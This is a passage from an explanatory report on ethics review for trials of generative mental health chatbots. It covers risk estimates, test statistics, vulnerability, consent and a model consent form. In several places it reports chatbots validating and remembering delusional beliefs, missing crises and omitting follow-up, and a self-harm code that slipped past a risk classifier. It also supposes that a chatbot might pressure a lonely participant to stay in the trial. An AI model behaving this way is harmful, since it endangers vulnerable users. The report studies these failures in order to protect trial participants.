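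Dependence has attracted more research, most of it correlational. Diel and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence. They warn that researchers often adapt such scales from questionnaires about smartphone or internet addiction, and that nobody has checked them against clinical assessments. A study that followed 3,843 adolescents found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but not the reverse. This may reassure developers more than trial committees, because if troubled people are the ones who become dependent, a depression trial recruits the people most at risk.

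Simple measures can reduce some of this risk. In the tests by Mock and colleagues, failures that encouraged emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15% when the chatbot had the safety instructions.

No study has measured how often chatbot users delay seeking care. The closest harm Diel and colleagues list is therapeutic misconception, in which a user overestimates what the chatbot can do for them. A trial could easily collect better evidence by asking every participant at the end whether they had postponed or cancelled an appointment, and comparing the answers between arms.

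The conceptual papers in their review raised privacy more often than any other harm, in 13 of 32 papers, but again gave no rates. The committee depends less on statistics here because it can read the contract with the vendor, find out how long the vendor keeps conversations and whether it trains models on them, and require changes. It should not assume that HIPAA, the American health privacy law, protects what participants type, because the law does not automatically apply to chatbots, even those sold as mental health support.

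### Harm that builds up over weeks

Suppose a participant tells the chatbot on Monday that a colleague has been cold to them, and the chatbot replies that this sounds painful. On Wednesday the participant says the colleague is turning the whole office against them. The chatbot refers back to Monday's conversation and says their instincts deserve respect. By the following week the participant is sleeping four hours a night and collecting evidence. A reviewer who saw either reply alone might approve it.

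Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), mostly psychiatrists and psychosis researchers, argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that much of the serious harm develops over days or weeks, as a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. The chatbot may validate a belief, remember it and validate it again, while the person loses sleep and withdraws from others. Most safety tests miss this process because they score only the last message of a short scripted exchange. Morrin and colleagues want evaluators to score whole dialogues turn by turn and to assess the person directly, for example by asking how certain they feel about a belief after a conversation, because people in very different mental states can type similar words.

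There is good evidence for part of this argument, that a bad reply can affect those that follow because each reply becomes input for the next. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on. To test this mechanism, they replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. Later replies were about 0.4 points less concerning on the ten-point scale than in the original version, and the difference lasted for at least five more turns.

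But their conversations stopped after ten turns, which could take as little as 15 minutes. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) came closer to weeks of use. They built simulated users from the real chat histories of 22 volunteers and ran each one through 60 sessions with a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions. Halfway through most runs, the simulated user had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety.

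The chatbot gave plainly bad advice in only 1.8% of sessions after a crisis, so a reviewer searching transcripts for dangerous sentences would find almost nothing wrong. Omissions were far more common. Even in runs where the user brought the crisis up again, 31% of sessions about suicidal thoughts and 67% of those about anxiety lacked support that clinicians expected. Most often, the chatbot failed to follow up or to suggest a plan for what to do next. After a crisis, 7.4% of its advice also pushed the user towards steps they were not ready for, compared with 2.3% in calm stretches of the same conversations.

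The evidence that harm builds up in real people over weeks is weaker. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, the median person had used a chatbot for 12 months, which is consistent with a slow build-up. But the dataset has no comparison group of unharmed long-term users, and people who are becoming unwell may talk to chatbots more. Replies also don't have to get worse as a conversation grows longer. Morrin and colleagues describe an OpenAI test in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as a conversation about suicide or self-harm went on, while the October version stayed fairly steady.

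If participants will use the chatbot for four weeks and it will remember what they say, the research team should test it over many linked sessions before the trial. The committee should also ask what will happen when the trial ends and participants lose access to the chatbot. Diel and colleagues cite interviews with 58 users of a companion chatbot called Soulmate, who described its shutdown in terms similar to those used for a bereavement. A trial that encourages lonely people to confide in a chatbot every night and then switches it off risks causing similar distress.

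### What a clean test result can show

Teams often report that they tested their chatbot and found no failures. The more tests they ran, the more reassuring this result is.

Suppose the chatbot fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the others. The chance that all n tests come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. If the true failure rate were any higher, a clean result would be a fluke of less than one in 20. So

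(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The makers of Woebot, a mental health chatbot, checked its safety before and after their trial. Before the trial, testers played 42 invented characters and saw the chatbot break none of its rules. Afterwards, Campellone, Flom and colleagues reviewed all 2,207 replies that the generative version had sent to 81 participants and again found no violations, as they report in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*.

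With 42 tests, the bound is 3/42, or about 7%, so the testers could have seen a perfect result even if the chatbot would fail one character in 14. With 2,207 replies, the bound falls to about 0.14%. If a larger trial sent 260 replies to each of 500 people, or 130,000 in total, that rate would still allow up to about 180 bad replies. The true number could be zero, but a committee that approves the trial on this evidence has to be willing to accept something like 180.

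The bound also covers only what the reviewers counted as a failure. For Woebot, a reply failed if it gave medical advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. When one participant said only that they felt hungover, the chatbot replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The reviewers marked this reply as undesirable, but it didn't count as a failure. The software also withheld from the language model any message it flagged as concerning, so a clean record is little evidence of how the model would have answered a suicidal message.

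For missed crises, the number of relevant tests can be much smaller than the total. Stamatis and colleagues apply the rule of three to their 600 randomly chosen conversations and get an upper bound of 0.5% on the share of all conversations in which Ash misses a crisis. But a participant in danger would want to know how often Ash misses a crisis when there is one, and only six of the 600 conversations can be used to estimate that. The rule of three is too rough for so few cases, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39%. The 80 cases from the larger audit, with their three failures, suggest that the true rate is far lower, though the random sample alone can't show that.

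Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 crisis conversations without a miss. If one conversation in 100 contains a crisis, as in the Ash sample, clinicians would have to read about 30,000 at random to find that many. A team can avoid this by simulating users and giving every one of them a crisis. VERA-MH, an automated test described in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), does this for suicide risk. General health tests are a poor substitute. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that suicidal thoughts and self-harm made up less than 0.7% of the queries in the test sets it examined, and that most of those came from forum posts rather than conversations.

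Simulated users also say what their designers thought of, so they can miss what a real user might write. One real user of Ash had invented a code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours showed how close the user was to acting. Ash's risk classifier did not flag later messages written only in this code. A team therefore needs simulations to produce enough crises, but it also needs real transcripts, where it can get them, to learn how people describe a crisis.

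### Why 2,207 replies are not 2,207 tests

The 0.14% figure was calculated as if the tests were independent, but replies to the same person are not. That person's vocabulary, problems and habits affect all of them, and each reply in a conversation depends on the earlier ones. In Woebot's data, the reviewers found four undesirable replies that broke no rule. Three of them went to one user in a single session, because the user wrote in Spanish and the chatbot answered in Spanish. A different user might not have triggered any of those three.

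Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If each person contributes m replies, and ρ measures how alike the results within one person are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), then n replies are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The 81 Woebot participants received about 27 replies each.

| Similarity within a person (ρ) | Independent tests that 2,207 replies are worth | Upper bound on the failure rate |
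|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,207 | 0.14% |
| 0.05 | about 950 | 0.31% |
| 0.2 | about 350 | 0.85% |
| 1 | 81 | 3.7% |

The committee can't tell from a clean result which row to use, because the team would need to see some failures to know whether they cluster in a few people. The cautious choice is to count people, which gives 3/81, or about 3.7%. At that rate, about 18 people in a trial of 500 could receive at least one bad reply.

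Even that may be optimistic, because the Woebot participants received about 27 replies each and the people in the larger trial would receive 260 each. If failures were independent, at 0.14% per reply, about 150 of the 500 participants would get at least one. If they clustered, a few people might get dozens each. The total could be 180 in either case, but the committee ought to care how the failures are distributed, because 150 people who each read one clumsy remark about alcohol will probably be fine, while five people whose delusions the chatbot confirms 36 times each may not be.

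Committees should be equally cautious about large simulations. Min and colleagues ran 14,256 simulations, but all were based on 22 people's chat histories, so they compared results user by user instead of treating every run as separate evidence. When Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated the same simulated user with the same chatbot, the scores had a similarity of 0.75. A committee that reads "we tested 10,000 conversations" should ask how many different people, real or simulated, took part in them.

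### Is a chatbot part of daily life?

These estimates help a committee decide whether a trial poses minimal risk, and so whether it can avoid review by the full board. Under US rules, the risk is minimal if the probability and magnitude of the anticipated harm are no greater "in and of themselves" than those people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations.

The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* reports that more than half of Americans have used a chatbot and a third of teenagers use one every day. It also reports that 22% of adults and 13% of under-18s have turned to chatbots for mental health advice. A researcher could argue that the 200 depressed adults in the imagined trial would face only what they could already find on their own phones, and with more supervision.

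The definition compares amounts of risk, but the risk of using a chatbot varies greatly with what people use it for. Asking for a soup recipe and confiding that you want to die are both common uses, but a committee can't infer the dangers of the second from the first. If only 22% of adults have ever sought mental health advice from a chatbot, it is a stretch to call this an ordinary encounter. Nobody has measured how often such conversations harm people, so committees can't yet use the everyday risk as a standard for comparison.

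Boards also disagree about whose daily life sets the standard for minimal risk. One reading uses the daily life of the people in the study. For many depressed adults, that may already include talking to ChatGPT most evenings, though *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* notes that estimates for patients are largely absent. The more dangerous participants' lives already are, the more risk this reading lets researchers add and still call minimal. HHS's advisory committee has recommended using the daily life of an average person in the general population, which avoids this problem. The board should still estimate the trial's risk for its actual participants, since a chatbot that is harmless to an average person may not be harmless to someone with psychosis. To count as minimal, that risk must not exceed the risks of the average person's daily life.

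A deeper objection to the comparison is that a common risk is not necessarily small, or one that researchers may impose for the sake of knowledge. People accept many everyday risks, such as driving, because they get something out of them. If companies released more reckless chatbots and millions of people used them, the level of risk that counts as minimal would rise, although nobody would be any safer.

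Defenders of the daily life argument can fairly reply that someone who would have confided in a consumer chatbot anyway may be better off with one that researchers are watching, and that blocking the trial does not protect them. This may justify the added risk, but it doesn't make the risk minimal. It also depends on whether participants already use chatbots this way, which the team can ask them at enrolment.

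On the present evidence, a month-long trial of a generative chatbot in depressed adults should not count as minimal risk. The full board would then review the trial, and could still approve it. That seems a modest requirement when the best available test cannot rule out 18 bad outcomes in 500 people. A chatbot that only helps healthy students plan their revision could reasonably get a lighter review.

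### Judging each part of the trial separately

So far we have treated a trial's risk as a single whole. In a 2004 article in *Nature Medicine*, the research ethics scholars Charles Weijer and Paul Miller pointed out that most trials combine procedures that might help the participant with procedures that serve only the science. Their method, component analysis, assesses the two kinds separately, with a different test for each.

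A procedure counts as therapeutic if enough evidence suggests it could benefit the participant. A therapeutic procedure passes if competent clinicians would honestly disagree about whether it is better or worse than the alternatives, a condition called equipoise. If a procedure serves only to answer the research question, the team must keep its risks as low as a sound design allows, and the knowledge must be worth the remaining risk. For vulnerable participants, that risk may be no more than a minor increase over minimal risk. The trial can go ahead only if every procedure passes.

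The method stops researchers from using a likely benefit in one part of a trial to excuse a needless risk in another. For example, the chatbot trial might include a long interview about childhood abuse, which the team wants only so that it can compare subgroups later. Even if the chatbot greatly relieves depression, that benefit can't justify the interview, which has to be worth doing for the knowledge alone. If it isn't, the committee can remove it and leave the rest of the trial intact.

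To apply the method to the chatbot itself, the committee must decide whether an untested chatbot is therapeutic at all. A team with promising results from an earlier trial can say that it is. A team that has just written some instructions for a commercial model has little evidence that its chatbot could help anyone. If the committee decides that this chatbot is a research procedure, its risks must pass the harder test, and they would probably fail it for participants whom the committee considers vulnerable. It would then be sensible for the team to try the chatbot on healthy volunteers first and come back with the results.

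Component analysis depends so heavily on whether a procedure is labelled "therapeutic" that some ethicists distrust the label. In 2007, David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed that committees drop the distinction between therapeutic and non-therapeutic procedures. Under their net risks test, a committee asks whether each procedure's risks to the participant exceed its benefits, compared with the participant's alternatives. If they do, it asks whether the knowledge to be gained justifies the excess risk. This avoids arguments about what counts as therapy, but it needs estimates of benefit and harm that chatbot researchers mostly don't have. Component analysis is easier to use when estimates are this poor, provided the committee asks for evidence before it accepts that a procedure is therapeutic.

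Either method is useful when a procedure has two purposes. If staff read transcripts every day to find people in danger, the reading protects participants, and the loss of privacy is easy to defend. If the company also wants to keep the transcripts for five years to train its next model, participants face a second privacy risk that brings them no benefit. The committee can approve the daily reading and refuse the five-year storage.

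## Who may take part, and can they give valid consent?

The same chatbot can pose a small risk to one participant and a serious risk to another. After estimating a trial's overall risk, a committee still has to decide whom the team may enrol and what those people must understand before they consent.

### Labels and layers

American rules deal with vulnerability mainly by naming groups, such as children, prisoners and people with impaired decision-making capacity. *Ethics in Practice and Ethnography* finds the same approach in the Belmont Report and the Declaration of Helsinki, which define people as vulnerable because of a shared characteristic. The approach assumes a standard participant, roughly a healthy adult who is free to refuse, and protects people who differ from that standard.

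The Argentine philosopher Florencia Luna criticised these "labels" in a 2009 article, *Elucidating the Concept of Vulnerability*, and proposed thinking in layers. A layer is a feature of someone's situation that makes a particular harm more likely. One person can have several layers, and can gain or lose them. In one of Luna's examples, a woman acquires a layer if she lives in a country that denies reproductive rights, and another if she is too poor to get around the law, but being a woman does not in itself make her vulnerable. *Vulnerability in practice*, by Victor, Luna and colleagues, also discusses triggers, which turn a layer into actual harm, and cascading effects, in which one harm leads to others.

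Suppose one of the 200 people in the imagined trial is a 52-year-old man with mild depression. He has a degree and a steady job, works from home, and has lived alone since his divorce. He fits none of the regulation's examples, but looking at his vulnerability in layers reveals several things to plan for.

| Layer | What could set off the harm | What the team could do |
|---|---|---|
| He has nobody to talk to in the evenings | The chatbot becomes his main company, then the trial ends | Tell him the end date early and reduce his access gradually |
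| Nobody would notice if he got worse | His mother dies in the second week | Ask him to name someone whom staff may ring, and check that the number works |
| He has waited five months for therapy | The clinic that holds the waiting list invites him to join | Have someone outside the clinic approach him |
| He hides his depression from colleagues | Staff ring him during a meeting | Let him choose how they introduce themselves and what they leave on voicemail |

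None of these measures implies that he can't decide for himself. If the board had simply labelled all depressed adults vulnerable, he might have had to take an unnecessary test of his decision-making capacity and still had no help when he lost access to the chatbot.

The main objection to assessing layers of vulnerability is practical. Almost everyone has some layer, so a committee with plenty of time could justify endless demands, while a hurried one might miss every layer. Group labels are crude, but a board is unlikely to overlook that a participant is 14. That crudeness has caused problems in research with refugees. Brun (2025), in *Vulnerability*, describes the trouble that categorical definitions cause in ethics review, and Humpage, Fozdar and colleagues (2019), in *Photovoice and refugee research*, argue for layers after comparing how two university committees handled consent in two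 similar studies. For chatbot trials it makes sense to use both. Fixed groups give a legal minimum that nobody can argue away, and layers help the team work out which safeguards a particular person needs.

### Extra American rules for prisoners and children

Two further parts of the Code of Federal Regulations protect prisoners and children in research that HHS conducts or funds. Many universities apply these protections to other research too, and the FDA has its own rules for children in device trials.

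For research in prisons, most of the review board's members must have no other connection with the prison, and at least one must be a prisoner or a prisoners' representative. The board has to find that volunteers outside prison would accept the same risks. It also needs assurance that parole boards will ignore participation, and prisoners must know this beforehand. Any advantages of taking part must not be so attractive, by prison standards, that they impair a prisoner's judgement. A tablet with a friendly chatbot could strongly attract people who spend most of the day locked up.

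HHS permits only certain kinds of research on prisoners. A trial of a depression chatbot would fit best in the category for practices that have a "reasonable probability" of improving the participant's health or well-being. If the trial also puts some prisoners in a control group that may not benefit, the Secretary of HHS must first consult experts and publish a notice that HHS intends to approve it. These rules are mostly about coercion, so a committee would have to consider on its own initiative the more specific danger that prison staff might read what an inmate confided to the chatbot.

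The rules on children apply to anyone too young, under local law, to consent to the treatments or procedures in the study, which does not always include everyone under 18. Some American states let younger teenagers consent to outpatient counselling, and a board might need legal advice on whether a chatbot counts as counselling. A child who is capable of assent must actively agree to take part, and failing to object is not enough. A parent or guardian must usually give permission as well. The exemption that covered the Sona study is not available for research with children.

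If the board finds more than minimal risk, as it should for a month-long trial with depressed participants, it has two main ways to approve the study:

- The chatbot offers the child a prospect of direct benefit. The benefit must justify the risk, and the balance must be at least as good as the child could get from the available alternatives. One parent's permission can be enough.
- The chatbot offers no such prospect. The risk may then be only a minor increase over minimal risk, and the study must be likely to produce knowledge of vital importance about the child's condition. Both parents must normally agree.

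A study that fits neither description can go ahead only if the Secretary of HHS approves it after consulting experts and inviting public comment. A team with little evidence that its chatbot helps anyone would struggle to meet the first description, and the way chatbots have responded to simulated suicidal teenagers makes it hard to call the increase in risk minor, as the second requires.

### Whom trials turn away

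People with suicidal thoughts are not on the regulation's list, but researchers often exclude them. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies, five of which excluded them. The trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College, also excluded people with severe depression, mania or psychosis. A study of Emohaa, a Chinese chatbot, excluded people who were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. The other 16 studies may not have admitted suicidal participants either, because some only evaluated prototypes and many gave little detail about their safety measures.

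*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* (Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent example from Timișoara, Romania, in which students could use a chatbot built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet between weekly group counselling sessions. The team excluded people with a current psychiatric disorder, suicidal thoughts or psychotropic medication. Of the 72 students they screened, 37 were eligible and 19 began. They reported no adverse events and no inappropriate conversations, but finding none in 19 people is compatible with a true rate of about one in seven, even among students this healthy. A committee can learn almost nothing from this result about people who are seriously ill.

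The Romanian team counted students as having "no suicidal ideation" even if they scored 1 on PHQ-9 item 9, which means such thoughts had bothered them on several days in the past two weeks. In the Sona study, a clinician telephoned participants who had the same score. A committee should therefore ask for the exact cut-off when a protocol excludes "suicidal participants".

Some eligibility rules exclude vulnerable people without mentioning risk. Sona's participants had to speak English, own a suitable smartphone, and have either a job or health insurance. Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that employment protects against suicide, so their sample may understate how common suicidal thoughts are among people who use chatbots for support. The MRCT Center suggests that committees ask whether the team will lend devices, pay for internet access and train people who are less comfortable with technology.

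### Including people with dementia or schizophrenia

Other teams have recruited people whom a cautious committee might expect them to exclude, and have adapted the setting to suit them. MindTalker used GPT-4 to help people with dementia talk about their memories. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, the developers went through eleven versions with dementia experts, therapists and users, and advised people to set up the program with a relative or carer present. A carer's presence helps people who might forget that they are talking to software, but it is less helpful to those who want to complain about the carer.

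*A conversational agent as a virtual therapist for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia* (Stefaniak, Gabor-Siatkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a talking program called Terabot on 35 inpatients in Warsaw. All were on a ward for people in partial or complete remission. The team required that their medication had been unchanged for a week and excluded anyone in an acute psychotic crisis. A facilitator sat in on every session, helped when the program misheard, and wrote down any distress or change in behaviour. The facilitators had no clinical experience and offered no therapy, but the sessions took place in the psychiatric hospital where the patients were already being treated.

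Terabot ran on Rasa, a platform for building dialogue systems from sample conversations, so the study is a better guide to supervising such patients than to how they would respond to generative replies. There is at least one small precedent for using generative replies, a pilot listed by Tulbure and colleagues in which 12 psychiatric inpatients had three to six supportive sessions with ChatGPT. Its researchers reported that the sessions were feasible and acceptable.

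### Should people with suicidal thoughts take part?

A team can defend excluding people with suicidal thoughts on several grounds. Chatbots still miss some crises, so the team can foresee harm if it recruits people who are likely to have one. It may also be unable to help in time. Sona's clinicians failed to reach more than half of the participants who triggered alerts. And the team would learn little from a small pilot, because something could go badly wrong with ten suicidal participants, but the team couldn't estimate from so few people how often that would happen.

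Supporters of exclusion can also argue that a university is more responsible for people it recruits than for people who come to harm while using a consumer chatbot at home.

However, excluding people from trials means that products go untested on some of the people who already use them. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite a survey of American adults with mental health conditions in which nearly half of those who used language models had used them for psychological support. A developer whose trial excluded suicidal people can still sell them the finished app, because app stores don't screen buyers with item 9. Buyers may see "clinically tested" and not realise that the test left out people like them.

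Screening at the start also protects people less than it appears to. In the second phase of the Sona study, 133 people reported suicidal thoughts at enrolment, but 172 had triggered an alert by the end of the month. Had the team turned away the first 133, it would still have had to respond to 39 people who had seemed safe when they joined. An exclusion rule also gives applicants a reason to lie, especially when the study pays. Someone who hides suicidal thoughts to get a place is worse off than someone the team knowingly admits and monitors.

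Every trial with depressed participants needs a crisis plan, whatever its entry rules. Whether a suicidal person would be safer in the trial or out of it is harder to judge, and depends largely on whether they already confide in a consumer chatbot.

There are several ways to include higher-risk people without simply opening the trial to everyone:

- Enrol in stages. The first 60 participants might all score zero on item 9, and the next 60 might include people who score 1. People with higher scores could join after a safety board had looked at both groups. A stage of 60 with no serious harm still leaves room for a true rate of about 5%, so staging will catch common failures but not rare ones.
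- Start on a ward, where staff can step in. This gives up some realism, because an afternoon session beside a facilitator is very different from a conversation in bed at 2 a.m. It may also add a layer of vulnerability, since an inpatient may worry that refusing will delay their discharge.
- Recruit through existing treatment. Most of the people whom Sona's clinicians reached, and whose treatment status was known, already had mental health care. A trial could require high-risk participants to name a clinician whom staff may contact.
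- Study people who already use consumer chatbots, with their consent, and give them nothing new. This adds little risk from the chatbot itself, though it can't show what a particular product would do to someone who had not chosen it.

A first pilot with 20 or 30 participants can reasonably exclude suicidal people. Excluding them is much harder to justify in a large trial meant to support selling a chatbot to depressed people in general. If the team thinks its chatbot is too dangerous for suicidal people to use under supervision, the committee should ask how the team plans to keep them from using it unsupervised after the trial.

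### What participants need to know

Federal rules require researchers to give people the information a reasonable person would want before consenting, in language they can understand, with the most important points first. Researchers must tell participants about foreseeable risks, suitable alternatives and the confidentiality of their records. If the risk is more than minimal, they must also explain whether compensation or treatment is available for an injury. The consent form can't ask anyone to give up their legal rights.

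Universities have begun to add requirements for AI. SDSU requires the consent document to explain how the study will use AI. Northeastern's *New Form* (2025) prompts researchers to describe problems such as hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Participants in a trial of a generative chatbot need to know at least six things.

1. They are talking to a machine. One sentence on a form is easily forgotten after two weeks of friendly conversation. The team should also test how the chatbot answers when a user asks whether it is human, because a misleading reply could undo what the form explained.

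2. It can be wrong, and it can be harmful. Rutgers' *AI in Human Subjects Research* (2025) offers sample wording for this, which researchers have to adapt. One sample sentence warns that harmful content may appear "rarely", a word that a team should use only if it has the evidence. Another states that researchers and clinicians review all AI outputs carefully. This may be true of software that advises doctors, but in a live chatbot trial it would usually be false.

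3. Particular people read the conversations at particular times. "We will monitor your chats" could mean that a nurse is reading along, or that a student will look at them on Thursday.

4. Certain answers or messages will lead to a call. Participants should know what these are, and whom staff will contact if they don't pick up. If staff may ask the police to check on someone, the form should mention it, because for some people a police visit is frightening or dangerous.

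5. The conversations go to other organisations. The form should name the company that runs the model, how long it keeps the text and whether it trains on it. Rutgers makes the lead researcher responsible for checking the company's terms before promising that data are anonymous. Removing a name may not be enough when a participant has described their ex-wife, their employer and their street.

6. Some data will stay after they leave. The MRCT Center wants participants to understand before they join that the study may keep their data if they withdraw. If a company has trained a model on the conversations, deletion is even harder. Training makes tiny changes to a huge set of numbers in response to all the text at once, so there is no separate record of one person's messages to erase.

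Rutgers also suggests telling participants that they can ask for a non-AI alternative at any time. In a randomised trial, letting people switch arms freely would spoil the comparison, so the team could instead promise to help anyone who leaves the trial find other support.

### Therapeutic misconception

People can read all of this and still misunderstand what they have joined. In 1982 the American psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and colleagues described participants in psychiatric studies who believed that staff would choose the best treatment for them, even though they had been told that treatments would be assigned at random. Appelbaum's team called this the therapeutic misconception. The term now covers the wider mistake of assuming that everything in a study is meant to help the participant, when some of it is meant to produce knowledge.

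A generative chatbot could make this mistake more likely. Its warm replies draw on problems the participant has already described, so they can feel like personal care. Participants given Rutgers' sample wording read that an AI may adapt to them and respond differently to other people. This is accurate, but a hopeful reader could think someone has adjusted the program to their needs. In the imagined trial, a computer assigns the chatbot at random, and the team will not replace it with another if the participant gets worse.

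The MRCT Center recommends checking that participants have understood the explanation. A few questions about concrete situations would be more informative than a tick box. The team could ask who decides which chatbot the participant will use, or what will happen if the participant writes on Saturday night that they want to die. If staff work only on weekdays, anyone who answers "someone will ring me straight away" needs a further explanation before they enrol.

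### The belief that someone is always watching

That last mistake could be fatal, because a person in danger might tell the chatbot instead of ringing a crisis line, and then wait for help that isn't coming.

Interviews from the Sona study show how hard it is to give people accurate expectations. Glasner and colleagues interviewed seven participants who had triggered a safety alert. Everyone had been told in the app in advance that a member of the clinical team would contact them if their answers raised concerns. Several were surprised to be contacted, including some who remembered the warning.

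These participants had seen the promise of human help but hadn't believed it. One expected "just an automated message", another had assumed the service was "100% ChatGPT", and a third was surprised that the call came on the same day. They had evidently learned from years of using apps that such a promise usually means a link to a hotline.

Most participants who got a call liked it, and one respected the app more because their information was "in a way, being monitored". This reaction is good for trust, but it should also worry a committee. Sona's clinicians did not work at weekends, when eight of the 50 alerts from conversations arrived. A participant called within minutes on a Tuesday may reasonably expect the same on a Sunday. Participants can therefore expect too little human attention before the first call and too much after it, so staff should repeat their working hours at the end of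 every call.

Seven interviews can't show how common these beliefs are. The interviewees had all been in contact with a clinician and had agreed to an hour-long interview for a $50 gift card, so people who resented or avoided the call were unlikely to be included.

Their suggestions are still useful. One wanted a separate page at sign-up, away from the terms of service, warning that staff might call. Another wanted to know how long the wait would be. A third felt uneasy about giving emergency contact numbers to a stranger who rang "out of the blue". The team could address all three concerns by briefly ringing every participant at enrolment to check their number, explain when staff work, and collect the emergency contact. At five minutes each, 200 calls would take about 17 hours, which is manageable for most trials.

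Clearer warnings may discourage honest answers. Glasner and colleagues point out that some participants may have under-reported suicidal thoughts because they knew that a call could follow. A vaguer warning might bring more honest answers, but it would hide a consequence that many people would want to know about. It would be better to make the consequence less alarming. Glasner and colleagues suggest reserving direct contact from clinicians for the more serious disclosures. People with milder thoughts could then get a message with resources, and would have less reason to hide them.

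### Capacity that changes during the trial

Clinicians usually judge whether someone can consent by checking that the person can understand the information, see how it applies to their own situation, weigh the options and state a choice. A diagnosis alone is not enough to tell. Most people with mild or moderate depression can do all four, and someone with schizophrenia may be able to do them one month but not the next.

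Chatbot trials are unusual in that the intervention itself may affect a participant's capacity to consent. Suppose a participant understood on the first day that software writes the replies. By the third week she is barely sleeping and believes the chatbot is a conscious being that has chosen her. She might still recite the consent form accurately, but she no longer believes it applies to her, so she has lost the understanding on which her consent depended.

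The team should decide in advance what to do if a participant becomes unwell. At enrolment, it can ask each person whom to contact if that happens and whether they would want to stop using the chatbot. If staff see warning signs, a clinician should speak to the participant, because a transcript alone may not show whether someone is joking, writing fiction or describing what they believe. If the participant can no longer decide, a representative with legal authority may be able to decide for them. The consent form should also explain when staff may end someone's participation without their agreement. An abrupt cut-off could distress the woman in the example, so a clinician should tell her that her access is ending and offer other help.

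Participants who remain well may need reminding too. The regulations require researchers, where appropriate, to promise to tell participants about any significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue. A change of language model or a serious incident in the trial would be a good reason to ask everyone again whether they still consent. In a four-week study, researchers could reasonably also ask once at the halfway point, in two or three sentences that cover who reads the messages and how to leave. Participants would soon tap through a notice shown before every conversation without reading it.

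Researchers should use a plain form or a member of staff, rather than the chatbot, to ask participants whether they want to leave the trial, because this puts less pressure on them. After a lonely person has received two weeks of friendly messages from a chatbot, it is a poor tool for finding out whether they want to leave, and it may well respond to a hesitant answer by encouraging them to stay.

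### Teenagers who would hide their use

A 15-year-old may talk to a chatbot about being gay and depressed when her parents know about neither. If a trial requires a parent's permission, she has to reveal at least that she wants help, so she will probably not apply. A trial that recruits only teenagers with informed, willing parents may produce reassuring results that do not apply to her.

A board can waive parental permission in two ways. The first is the general waiver of consent, which would rarely be available for trials with depressed teenagers because it requires minimal risk. The second is in the rules on children and has no minimal-risk condition. It applies when a study is designed for a condition or a population for which parental permission "is not a reasonable requirement to protect the subjects"; the regulation gives the example of neglected or abused children. The team must put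 another suitable protection in place, and the waiver must be consistent with state and federal law.

A board should not extend this waiver to every teenager who would prefer privacy. Many parents would be worried but helpful, and they are often best able to keep a suicidal child safe at night. The case for a waiver is stronger when a study is specifically about young people who could face violence or homelessness if their parents were asked for permission. An independent clinician could then meet each applicant and help her choose another adult to support her.

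Even then, the team can't promise complete secrecy. Staff may have to tell her parents or the emergency services if she is in immediate danger, and she needs to know that before her first conversation. In Britain, by contrast, 16- and 17-year-olds can generally consent for themselves to research other than medicine trials, and the Nook trial will recruit from age 16. A 15-year-old in Britain could still face much the same problem.

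### A model consent passage

Rutgers recommends writing consent forms at a sixth-grade reading level, about that of a 12-year-old. The passage below would go near the start of the form for the imagined trial, and the rest of the form would cover the other legal requirements.

> In this research study, you will use a chatbot for four weeks. A computer will pick one of two chatbots for you by chance. Nobody will choose the one that is best for you. The study does not replace treatment, and you can get other help at any time. Both chatbots are computer programs, and one uses AI to write its replies. No person checks the replies before you see them, and some may be wrong or upsetting. Do not start, stop or change any medicine because of what a chatbot tells you. **Nobody watches your chats all the time.** Software looks for signs of danger, but it can miss them. Our staff read the chats it flags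 from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., Monday to Friday. Nobody will read them at night or on weekends. If you may hurt yourself, call or text 988, or call 911. Do not wait for us. **A real person may call you.** We will call if your answers or chats suggest that you are thinking about suicide. During staff hours, we will try to call within one hour. If we cannot reach you, we may call the person you named. If we think you are in danger, we may ask emergency services to visit you. This could include the police. [Company] runs the AI and keeps your chats for 30 days. It is not allowed to use them to train its AI. We will keep a copy for seven years. You can leave the study at any time. We will then stop collecting your chats, but we will keep the ones you have already sent.

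The team would have to change any detail that is not true of its own study. A committee might also read the third paragraph and decide that leaving messages unread all weekend is unacceptable in a trial with depressed people. The team would then have to hire weekend staff, because rewriting the paragraph would not solve the problem.

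## When is it fair to randomise people between a generative and a scripted chatbot?

Anyone who signs the form above agrees to let a computer assign their chatbot at random. A clinician who cared only about that person would choose the chatbot more likely to help, so the research team must justify random assignment to the committee. The usual justification is equipoise, the genuine uncertainty about which arm is better that component analysis also requires. Ethicists have argued for half a century about whose uncertainty counts, and some think a trial can be fair without equipoise.

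### One doctor's doubt, or a divided profession

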